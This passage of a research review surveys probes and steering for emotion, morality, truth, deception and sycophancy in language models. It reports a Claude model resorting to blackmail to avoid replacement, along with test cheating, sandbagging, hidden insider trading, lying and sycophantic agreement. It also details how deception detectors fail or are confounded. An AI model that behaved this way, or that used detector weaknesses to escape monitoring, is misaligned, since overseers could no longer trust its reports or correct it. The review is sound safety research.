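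Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, show how much the choice of data affects emotion probes. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to choose between six emotions from the activation at the last token. At the best layer, the probes were 57% accurate on tweets and 97% accurate on texts written by a language model. Asking the model to identify the emotion raised the accuracy on tweets to 81%, so part of the difficulty was that nothing had prompted the model to summarise the emotion at the end of a tweet. The emotion directions worked almost as well on other datasets as on the ones they came from, at least for deciding which of two texts expressed a given emotion.

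### Emotion concepts in Claude

The most detailed study of emotion so far is by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. These Anthropic researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics per emotion. The instructions banned the emotion's name and its synonyms. For each story they averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over all the stories for an emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions:

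$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'=1}^{171}\bar h_{e'}$$

This removes what all the stories have in common, such as their narrative form. To reduce other confounds, they also collected activations on emotionally neutral conversations, found the main directions in which these activations varied, and removed those directions from each $v_e$.

The resulting vectors vary most along a direction from fear to joy, which accounts for 26% of the variance and correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness. The second direction accounts for 15% and correlates at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, or intensity. Sentiment corresponds roughly to the first direction, so it captures much of how emotions differ, but far from all of it. The researchers weren't surprised by this arrangement and expected that even a simple embedding of the stories might reproduce it.

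Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much word associations can explain. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that another model had written from the same prompt, covering 12 emotions, and represented each story as the average of its words' fixed vectors. These averages separated each emotion from the other 11 with a mean AUROC of 0.84–0.88 on new topics. A direction built only from the emotion's name reached 0.75–0.80. Banning the word "desperate" doesn't help much if the story is about a man who faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife, because the words for those events are also associated with desperation.

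The stories alone are therefore weak evidence that Claude represents emotions by meaning. Barenholtz accepts that this criticism doesn't apply to tests where the words hardly change. In one, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The two versions differ only in the dose, 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. The "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous dose, but only in later layers, and most clearly just before Claude's reply.

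This is the study's closest example to the calm description of cruelty, because the message is cheerful but the situation is terrible. It also shows that the vector doesn't simply measure the speaker's mood.

In another pair of prompts, a user says that their marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In early layers, the "happy" vector was about equally active on the party description in both versions, but in late layers it was more active after "good". A model needs this kind of carry-over to recognize the sarcastic compliment, because "brilliant work" means different things after a success and after a disaster. Negation followed a similar pattern. When an emotion word came after "not feeling", the response to it in early layers was much the same as without the "not", but by late layers it had dropped to nearly zero.

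The vectors track the emotion relevant to the current or next few words, rather than a character's lasting state. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to find a probe for the lasting state, using dialogues in which characters hide their feelings or talk about something else. When the character hid the emotion, the probe picked the correct one of 15 emotions 76% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing, so hidden emotion was readable in the sense used earlier. But the probe did not transfer to ordinary documents, where the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of the training data.

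Unlike many concept directions, the emotion vectors have clear effects on behaviour. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude considered an activity made it more likely to prefer that activity, and adding "hostile" made it less likely to. The researchers also tested an earlier version of the model in a scenario where it learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. It resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the usual size of an activation, raised this to 72%, while adding "calm" or subtracting "desperate" reduced it to zero. These two vectors also changed how often Claude cheated on programming tests, and adding "loving" made it more sycophantic.

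Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the difference between positive and negative sentiment can't fully explain the effects. They also depend on strength, as Hewitt's experiments would suggest. Adding a little anger increased blackmail, but adding a lot made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer use the secret as a threat.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and don't claim that Claude feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a reply to the study, argues that even the functional comparison is only partly justified, because emotions in animals also reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, which the vectors don't appear to do.

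### Moral categories

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) looked for the six categories of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory of what moral intuitions are about. The categories are care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 40 pairs of sentences for each category, with one moral and one neutral sentence in each pair. In the small open model OLMo-2 1B, every category's probe reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer and at least 94% in the first layer.

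These scores are weak evidence about the categories. Each probe had only 16 test sentences, so a perfect result is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%. More importantly, all the negative examples were neutral, so the loyalty probe could score well without distinguishing loyalty from fairness.

The directions of the six moral probes overlapped, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for probes built the same way for six non-moral concepts. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the moral categories are distinct but share a component.

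The comparison is a little generous, because the non-moral concepts included tense, grammaticality and topic, which have no obvious connection to one another. Using six emotions instead would have been a harder test. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the shared component could be emotional charge rather than morality.

The theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, will form one group and that loyalty, authority and sanctity, which hold communities together, will form another. The test found no sign of this. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, in 10 of the 16 layers. But six categories can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so the test could not have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

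The probe directions still ranked short narratives about moral dilemmas above their neutral partners in more than 90% of pairs. But the thresholds learned from simple sentences often failed on these narratives, especially for loyalty and authority. A probe might therefore rank a story about a drowned puppy above a neutral story and still not flag it.

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, compared moral judgement with other kinds of disapproval. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and kept 227 pairs that five annotators had checked. Some pairs involved a moral standard, and others involved etiquette, prudence, taste or the quality of evidence. A third group described good and bad things without judging anyone's conduct.

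One study identified the ten attention heads in each of 14 models that most affected how the model completed phrases ending in "is morally". These heads were just as important for non-moral judgements. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on non-moral ones, and this ratio was 0.90 when the prompt left out "morally". The sparse autoencoder features that had seemed moral mostly responded to the word "morally" itself.

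The heads also matter when a prompt doesn't ask for a verdict, so they would probably respond to the calm description of cruelty. But when the prompt didn't include the word "morally", they were equally important for phrases in which something good or bad simply happens to a person, so on their own they might not distinguish cruelty from an accident.

The models have the information needed to tell moral standards from others. When Liga and colleagues asked what each pair was "a matter of", every model favoured the annotators' answer over four other options for 81–92% of the prompts. This information had only a small influence on the judgements. Removing or replacing the direction that carries it weakened the preference for the morally better version by only 2–11% in seven of the eight models they tested.

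## Truth, lying and deception

Insults and praise usually contain telltale words, but "Hanoi is in Vietnam" and "Hanoi is in Poland" differ only in the name of a country. To tell which one is true, a probe can't rely on tone or vocabulary and has to use something the model has learned about the world. The labels "true", "honest" and "deceptive" can also refer to five different things, and most datasets mix some of them up. The examples here are invented.

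| What happens | Example | What a training set needs to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| A statement is true | Canberra is the capital of Australia | Statements that the model gets wrong |
| The model represents a statement as true | A model has picked up the misconception that the capital is Sydney | The same statements, with labels that follow the model's answers |
| The model plays a character who says something false | As a medieval physician, it blames an illness on too much bile | True and false answers in the same role |
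| The model lies | Its instructions mention a laptop's faulty battery, and it tells a customer the battery is fine | Honest mistakes and open fiction as negative examples |
| The model misleads without a false sentence | Asked about the same battery, it replies that most buyers love the laptop | Accurate answers that differ only in whether they mislead |

Most truth datasets consist of simple facts that the model knows, so they can't separate what is true from what the model represents as true. When a deception dataset puts the same sentence under opposite instructions, a probe may learn lying, acting or something else about the instruction, but it can't rely on truth alone because the sentence doesn't change. Other deception datasets pair one prompt with an honest and a deceptive answer. If the deceptive answer contradicts a fact in the prompt, the probe can learn whether an answer agrees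 with the prompt.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) show in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that even single cases are hard to label. One benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, which the benchmark would count as dishonest. But it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as if writing a story, so it may not have been trying to deceive anyone. In another test, the prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. Gemini was very hard to talk out of this, and Smith and colleagues think the prompt had changed its belief instead of making it lie. A smaller Google model, Gemma 3, gave a wrong answer to a would-be bioterrorist's question about viruses, but then told the user that the answer was deliberate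 sabotage, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to deceive them.

### From contrast-consistent search to truth directions

Contrast-consistent search, the label-free method from 2022, adds "Yes" and "No" to a statement such as "Cats are mammals" and reads the activations for both versions. A linear probe turns these into two probabilities, $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$, and training minimises the average of

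$$\big(p^{+} - (1-p^{-})\big)^2 + \min(p^{+},\, p^{-})^2$$

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second part penalises a probe that gives 0.5 to everything, which would otherwise have zero loss. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

This loss doesn't refer to truth. Any property that is always opposite in the two versions satisfies it, including the presence of the word "Yes", so researchers first subtract the average activation of each version. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", because if a probe's probabilities add up to 1, swapping $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$ throughout leaves its loss unchanged.

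Marks and Tegmark used labels instead. They built sets of simple true and false statements on topics such as city locations and the meanings of Spanish words, and found that a difference in means from one topic could often classify statements about another. This suggested that models have a general truth direction. However, Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that earlier truth probes failed on negated versions of the statements they were trained on.

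In 2024, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler explained such failures with two directions. Along one of them, true statements lie above false ones whether or not they contain a negation. Along the other, the order reverses for negated statements. Suppose the activations along these two directions are as follows:

| Statement | Activation | Score with (2, 3) | Score with (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
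| Hanoi is in Vietnam (true) | (1, 1.5) | 6.5 | 2 |
| Hanoi is in Poland (false) | (−1, −1.5) | −6.5 | −2 |
| Hanoi is not in Poland (true) | (1, −1.5) | −2.5 | 2 |
| Hanoi is not in Vietnam (false) | (−1, 1.5) | 2.5 | −2 |

The difference in means for the two affirmative statements is (2, 3), which misclassifies both negated statements. When the training set includes all four statements, the difference is (2, 0), and every score has the correct sign. Training on more varied topics also seems to help. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% in accuracy on unfamiliar data, while training on more than 40 datasets made them robust.

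### Harmful and safe statements

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, used contrast-consistent search to test whether 16 models, with 110 million to 9 billion parameters, treat opposite statements consistently. They wrote pairs of harmful and safe statements. Some pairs are rephrasings, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields", and others differ by a negation. In the dataset that contains only negated pairs, the word "not" occurs in 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones, so its presence hardly predicts whether a statement is harmful.

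A consistent probe should agree with one statement in each pair and reject the other. Sadiekh and colleagues measure failures with a contradiction index:

$$CI = p^{+}_{\text{safe}}\; p^{+}_{\text{harm}} + p^{-}_{\text{safe}}\; p^{-}_{\text{harm}}$$

If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.92 for the safe statement and 0.14 for the harmful one, with the rest going to "No", the index is 0.20. If it agrees with both statements, with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.88 for "Yes", the index is 0.77. A probe that always gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5 has an index of 0.5.

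In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the probes separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of layers, compared with 1.6% in smaller models. The median index at that level of accuracy was 0.41, only slightly better than an uninformative probe, so the probes often ordered the statements correctly without strongly rejecting either one. Instruction-tuned models were more consistent than others.

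A control experiment replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the index by 0.32 on average, while the difference between negated and rephrased pairs was only 0.07. The probes therefore seem to respond to what "not" does to a sentence.

Sadiekh and colleagues interpret the probe's scores as the model's beliefs. But the safe statements are mostly true, kind and socially acceptable, so a probe for social approval could pass the same test. Separating these properties would require testing the probe on unpleasant truths, such as "Smoking causes lung cancer", and pleasant falsehoods, such as "Nobody goes hungry any more".

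### Instructed honesty and dishonesty

A deception monitor has to detect when a model's output differs from what the model internally represents as true. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained a probe for this in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world, then inserted the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. They fitted a logistic regression to the activations at every token of the reply except the last five. For a sentence about the blue whale being the largest mammal, this leaves little more than "The blue whale is the", which isn't yet true or false, so the probe has to learn the effect of the instruction.

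The researchers then tested the probe on replies the model wrote itself. In one scenario, a trading agent uses inside information and hides this from its manager. In others, the model deliberately does badly on a capability test or plays a character with a reason to lie. Natarajan and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.96 in scenarios such as insider trading and deliberate underperformance. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary replies, the probe reportedly caught at least 96% of the deceptive ones.

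In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the 96% only by copying what appears to be an error in the published code. The method was supposed to average the scores within each reply and then set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary replies exceeded it, but the code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens. Correcting this lowered the share of lies caught in the role-playing scenario to 73.2% but didn't affect the AUROC.

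The probe also flags some honest text as deceptive. In an example from Natarajan and colleagues, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. A customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the probe flags the answer. It also flags many harmless pieces of fiction. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe flags truthful answers when the model's role calls for a lie.

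### Matching the instructions to the deception

Since the wording of the instructions explains most of the variation in such probes' performance, Natarajan and colleagues tried tailoring it to the kind of deception. They used a language model to write 16 pairs of instructions, each for one kind, such as evasion, exaggeration or concealment. The dishonest instruction for concealment, for example, tells the model to hide how it knows things or to leave out relevant context. They trained a probe with each pair on Gemma-2-9B and tested all the probes on ten datasets. These are the AUROCs for the original instructions and for whichever new pair did best on each dataset:

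| Dataset | Original instructions | Best new pair |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Denying well-known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The scores in the last column are too optimistic, because the researchers chose the best of 16 probes using the same data on which they report its score. A single probe chosen on separate examples averaged only 0.721. In a fairer test, they picked the best probe for a dataset on half of its examples, and it came first again on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On new texts they generated for each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases but was among the three best probes in only 8.

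The 16 instructions probably don't correspond to 16 separate concepts, since the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.85. Deception was easy to read when probes were trained directly on a dataset, with scores of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, but it was harder to get probes to work on data they weren't trained on.

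Cooney and colleagues also tried the more varied instructions on 31 models prompted to lie for many different reasons. Median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) was 0.81, versus 0.84 with the original instructions. But they used the same detector for every kind of lie, so the result suggests that varied instructions don't produce a better universal probe. It isn't evidence against matching detectors to kinds of lie.

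### Transfer between kinds of lie

Probes easily detect lies that differ from their training examples only in topic. In *Rift* (2026), a probe on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on lies about geography and perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all the lies followed the same template, so the probe may have detected the template.

Ying and colleagues tested probes on a wider range of statements in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) transferred well to the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In the first, the model changes its answer to agree with a user. In the second, the model is prompted to play a dishonest person, and true statements are labeled as lies because the user expects false ones.

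The AUROC of about 0.55 on the reversed labels suggests that the probes had learned a mix of literal truth and doing what the context calls for. A probe for literal truth alone should rank these statements backwards and score near 0, while a probe for doing what the context calls for should score near 1.

A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence for a general truth direction. But this probe has to score true statements above false ones in the ordinary data and below them in the reversed data, so it can't be measuring literal truth.

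They also report that the geometry of two probes predicts transfer almost perfectly. For probes with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, they compute

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, against 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The formula is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B works well there, any probe whose scores agree with B's must work too, so the close fit is unsurprising. It also can't predict transfer to a kind of lie for which nobody has a working probe.

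Ying and colleagues also found that steering along the general direction slightly reduced a smaller Llama model's preference for correct answers, while steering along most dataset-specific directions slightly increased it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports a mismatch between how well deception can be detected and how well it can be controlled.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about what these probes detect. The researchers had three models answer questions as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or an astronomer who puts the Earth at the centre of the universe. They counted a character's falsehood as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently said.

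In their easier test, the true answers follow an ordinary prompt and the false ones follow the character's prompt, so a probe could do well by recognising the prompt. In the harder test, both answers follow the character's prompt. A separate test pits truth against obedience. The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and the correct answer comes in round brackets while the wrong one comes in square ones. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

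| Training data | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts, as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and deceptive answers to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

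The four older probes in the table gave higher truthfulness scores to wrong answers that followed instructions than to correct answers that didn't. This fits the Boeing example, where the honest spokesperson was also disobeying instructions. It also weakens Natarajan and colleagues' conclusion that their probes detect an intent to deceive.

The probe in the last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own. Its training data includes prompts that order the model to give the wrong answer, so obedience no longer predicts truth. Its perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising. Its 0.976 with characters is impressive because its training data contained no characters. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two other tests, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

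Whether the older probes failed depends on the concept they are meant to isolate. A probe that labels false claims as true when a model plays a flat-earther is poor at detecting falsehood, but it could still be good at detecting deception, since an actor who stays in character isn't deceiving anyone.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) expected outright fabrications to be easier to detect than omissions and exaggerations. They trained probes on each kind from the DolusChat dataset and tested them on four other sets of lies. No ranking of the three kinds held across test sets and layers, and a mixture of all three was never the best training data. Training on omissions, which come closest of the three to misleading without saying anything false, worked best when the model denied having dangerous knowledge.

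A linear probe trained on fabrications scored well below chance on those denials, with an AUROC of about 0.14. A probe trained on the denials themselves, using activations after a follow-up question, reached 0.94. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents the two kinds of lie in opposite ways. Obedience is a simpler explanation, because denying dangerous knowledge is a lie here but also close to what safety training rewards.

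Lies that come from training instead of a prompt are even harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned models covering 13 combinations of base model and hidden behaviour. One model was trained to treat the user as a woman. It uses feminine forms when the user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, but when asked directly, it replies that it doesn't know the user's gender. On these fine-tuned models, the median balanced accuracy of the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.85 to 0.52, barely above chance. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the loss in accuracy came from the threshold.

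A probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. To find out why, Cooney and colleagues prompted a model without the special training to be secretive about gender in the same way. The instruction probe still did no better than chance, but the "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, which suggests that the training itself had made the lie harder for that probe to detect.

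### Could any probe capture truth in general?

Better training data might fix many of these failures. Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, argues that no training data could produce a perfect truth probe. The argument adapts a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski, which shows that no sufficiently expressive language can contain a complete truth predicate for its own sentences. It runs as follows:

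1. A perfect truth probe would correctly label every English sentence TRUE or FALSE.
2. English can describe the model, the probe and the probe's outputs.
3. English therefore contains the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."
4. If the probe outputs TRUE, the sentence is false, so the probe is wrong.
5. If the probe outputs FALSE, the sentence is true, so the probe is wrong again.
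6. A perfect truth probe therefore can't exist.

If we drop the first premise and let the probe output a degree of truth between 0 and 1, it can consistently score "This sentence is not true". The score $x$ has to equal $1-x$, so it is 0.5. But Jansma gives another sentence that has no consistent score, "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5". Any score below 0.5 makes it true, and any other score makes it false. Banning such sharp statements about scores would avoid the problem, but then the probe would no longer cover all of English.

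Jansma also tried this on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. A simple truth probe classified 94% of 36 ordinary sentences correctly but gave scattered scores to sentences about the probe's own output. It correctly classified "This sentence is written in English", so self-reference alone wasn't the problem. The experiment illustrates the argument, which doesn't depend on the scores.

The argument is valid but proves less than its title suggests. It doesn't depend on activations or directions, so it also applies to a person who has to label every sentence true or false. It guarantees only that each probe misclassifies some sentences about itself. Once the probe has produced an output, these sentences are true or false rather than paradoxical, and a second probe could classify them correctly.

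The argument poses little problem for practical detectors. It does not rule out a probe that is right about every statement on capitals, batteries and insider trades, and a developer could filter out statements about the probe itself.

Lie detectors have a further defence because they target what the model believes, and a model can be wrong about what a probe will output. Suppose the model expects the probe to output TRUE for the sentence in step 3, and therefore believes that the sentence is false. If the probe outputs FALSE, the sentence is true, but the probe has still described the model's belief correctly.

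## Deference, agreement and flattery

Several of the truth probes in the previous section responded to whether an answer followed instructions. Deference is a separate concept from truth, and it is just as easy to confuse with related concepts.

Deference means giving way to another's view or instruction because of who holds it. The wording of a reply rarely shows whether the model gave way for that reason. In each of the invented exchanges below, a user and a model discuss which planet is hottest, and the model replies "You're right". The correct answer is Venus, although Mercury is closer to the Sun.

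| What happens | What "You're right" expresses |
|---|---|
| The model has said Venus. The user mentions being an astronomer and says it's Mercury. | Deference |
| The user says Venus, which the model would have said anyway. | Correct agreement |
| The model has wrongly said Mercury. The user pastes a table of measured temperatures. | Updating on evidence |
| The user says Mercury. The model continues, "it's the closest to the Sun, but Venus is hotter." | Politeness |
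| The developer has told the model to play a quiz host who accepts every answer. The user says Mercury. | Obedience to a rule |

Praise ("You're right, what a brilliant point") can accompany any of these. Papers use "sycophancy" for both flattery and deference to a user's mistaken beliefs, which is one reason their results are hard to compare.

Identifying deference requires knowing what the model would have said if the user had not stated a belief. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) therefore presents each question with and without the user's stated belief, and defines sycophancy as a change of answer caused by that belief. Such a change can still be reasonable. *Pander Score* (2026) gives the example of a patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis, and it discards prompts that contain new evidence.

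Even without evidence, the effect of a user's claim has two parts. Let $p$ be the chance that the model gives a particular wrong answer when nobody suggests it, when a stranger does, or when the user does:

$$p_{\text{user}} - p_{\text{nobody}} = (p_{\text{stranger}} - p_{\text{nobody}}) + (p_{\text{user}} - p_{\text{stranger}})$$

Suppose these chances are 30% when the user makes the claim, 20% when the stranger makes it and 5% when nobody does. Of the 25-point difference between the user and nobody, 15 points come from the claim being in the prompt and 10 from the user making it rather than the stranger. Most sycophancy studies measure the full 25-point difference.

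*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested how four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, responded to the same false claim from different sources. The models adopted the claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but far more often still when it came from an expert, reference work or lookup tool. Whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer made little difference. Much of what looks like pleasing the user therefore seems to be a general tendency to adopt claims from the prompt. This makes deference harder to isolate, because the same tendency lets a model accept a valid correction.

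### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues labelled replies by comparing the user's claim with the correct answer. If the model repeats a user's claim that 18 − 12 is 5, the reply is sycophantic agreement, whereas repeating a claim that it is 6 is genuine agreement. To rule out ignorance as the reason for repeating a wrong answer, the researchers kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when nobody made a claim. They also added praise to some replies, whether or not the user was right. The user was introduced as a mathematics professor at Caltech, so calling them brilliant for simple subtraction was excessive. Similar but unflattering remarks, such as "That's a passable question", served as controls.

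Taking a difference in means at the end of the reply gave a direction for each behaviour. In Qwen3-30B, these directions separated the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5 to 15 and above 0.97 between layers 20 and 30. The cosine between the two agreement directions fell from about 0.99 in the earliest layers to 0.07 by layer 25. Praise was separable by layer 8, and its direction stayed nearly at right angles to both agreement directions.

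Steering along each direction also changed the corresponding behaviour. Averaged over the layers of Qwen3-30B, steering along the sycophantic direction changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points and the other behaviours by about 1 point at most. The effects were much smaller on TruthfulQA, where the model already agreed with 49.8% of users' misconceptions. Strong steering raised this to 52.7% or lowered it to 45.3%, depending on its sign.

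The two kinds of agreement are clearly separable, but this doesn't require the model to have a direction for sycophancy. Suppose its activations contain just two numbers, one for whether the reply agrees with the user and one for whether it states a falsehood:

| Reply | Activation | Score with (1, 1) | Score with (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a false claim | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Agrees with a true claim | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
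| Corrects a false claim | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects a true claim | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |

With equal numbers of all four replies, the difference in means points along (1, 1) for sycophantic agreement and (1, −1) for genuine agreement. Each direction gives its own behaviour the highest score, and the two are at right angles. In an early layer that doesn't yet represent falsehood, both would point along (1, 0), with a cosine of 1. So the toy model, which uses only agreement and truth, has much the same geometry as Qwen.

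It also predicts the selective steering. Adding (1, 1) pushes the model towards agreeing and towards saying something false. Both pushes favour repeating the user's claim when it is false, but they cancel when it is true, so genuine agreement stays the same.

This explanation doesn't cover praise, and the separation between praise and agreement is the study's strongest evidence of specificity. Praise also has the most obvious vocabulary of the three, and the researchers wrote the flattering replies themselves, so it is unknown how well the direction detects natural flattery.

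### Steering that also reduces honest agreement

A direction derived from a cruder contrast is less selective. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) gave Llama-3-8B both sides of 25 topics in separate conversations. On seven topics, mostly matters of taste, the model usually agreed with both sides, for example that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. On well-established facts, such as the shape of the Earth, it usually agreed with the true side and almost never with the false one.

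Buchan subtracted the average activation before agreeing replies from the average before disagreeing ones, and added the result at layer 8. At a strength of 1, agreement on the seven topics fell from about 93% to 33%, while agreement with true statements fell from about 96% to 78%. At a strength of 2, they fell to 9% and 72%. The direction therefore reduces agreement in general, including agreement that the Earth is round, but it reduces indiscriminate agreement much more.

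None of Buchan's geometric measures explains the difference. The activations for the two kinds of agreement varied along largely different directions, so the model represents them differently, but the steering direction overlapped almost equally with both groups. The groups were also similar in the size and spread of their activations and in how these changed across layers. Buchan suggests that the difference may arise while the model generates its reply, or may lie in individual attention heads, the parallel units within each attention layer. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) trains probes on individual heads and steers them.

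A simpler explanation may be that the model started with much higher log-odds of agreeing that the Earth is round than that cats are better than dogs. Buchan measured agreement by sampling 20 replies per statement, which can't distinguish a 99% chance of agreeing (log-odds of 4.6) from a 99.999% chance (11.5). An intervention that subtracts 5 from both log-odds would reduce the first chance to 40% and leave the second at 99.8%.

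Whether this was deference is also debatable. The prompt told the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation and to give its genuine opinion, not a balanced analysis. With a neutral prompt, agreement on the same topics was only 5%. The model may have been playing an agreeable friend, which is closer to obeying a rule than to deferring.

### One kind of sycophancy or several

Giving in on a fact and giving in on an opinion could be one concept or two. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, used scripted conversations in which a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant corrects the claim or stays neutral, and the user pushes back. Two models then wrote the next reply, and GPT-5 labelled whether they had given in. The researchers balanced the length of the conversations and drew the user's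 objection from the same ten phrases for both kinds. These are the AUROCs of their probes:

| Training data | Test data | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The steering directions for the two kinds of giving in had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Giving in therefore looks like one concept in Gemma but two in Llama, so claims about whether sycophancy is one concept should be specific to a model. A probe trained on both kinds scored at least 0.92 on each in both models. The probe uses the activation at the end of the finished reply, so it may partly detect phrases that signal giving in.

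Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by apparent motive instead. They put Gemma-2-9B in 948 situations with social pressure and used system prompts to give it one of three personas, which agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. They then subtracted the activation for the same situation under a neutral prompt:

$$\delta_{\text{persona}} = h_{\text{persona}} - h_{\text{neutral}}$$

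The three personas shared nearly the same main direction of variation and differed along less prominent ones. Adding a persona's top eight directions to a neutral run recovered 98% of the persona's effect for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing such directions from a persona's own run changed little, so the model evidently has other ways to produce the behaviour.

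Linear probes separated the personas perfectly from layer 14, while a language model that read only the replies identified the right condition 57.8% of the time. Jain and colleagues conclude that the personas differ more internally than in their output. But the activations also reflect the system prompt, which the language model reading the replies didn't see, and a classifier that read the prompts would presumably have separated the personas perfectly too.

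A better test replaced the personas with situations that each create one kind of pressure. Probes still separated the three modes with 96.7% accuracy, although the wording of the situations may have revealed the labels. The probes transferred poorly between persona prompts and situations until the researchers removed a constant offset, which raised transfer accuracy to 81.7%. This suggests that the probes detect something beyond the persona prompts, but it could be the kind of social situation, such as flattery or an impending argument, rather than a motive for agreeing.

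### The overlap with lying

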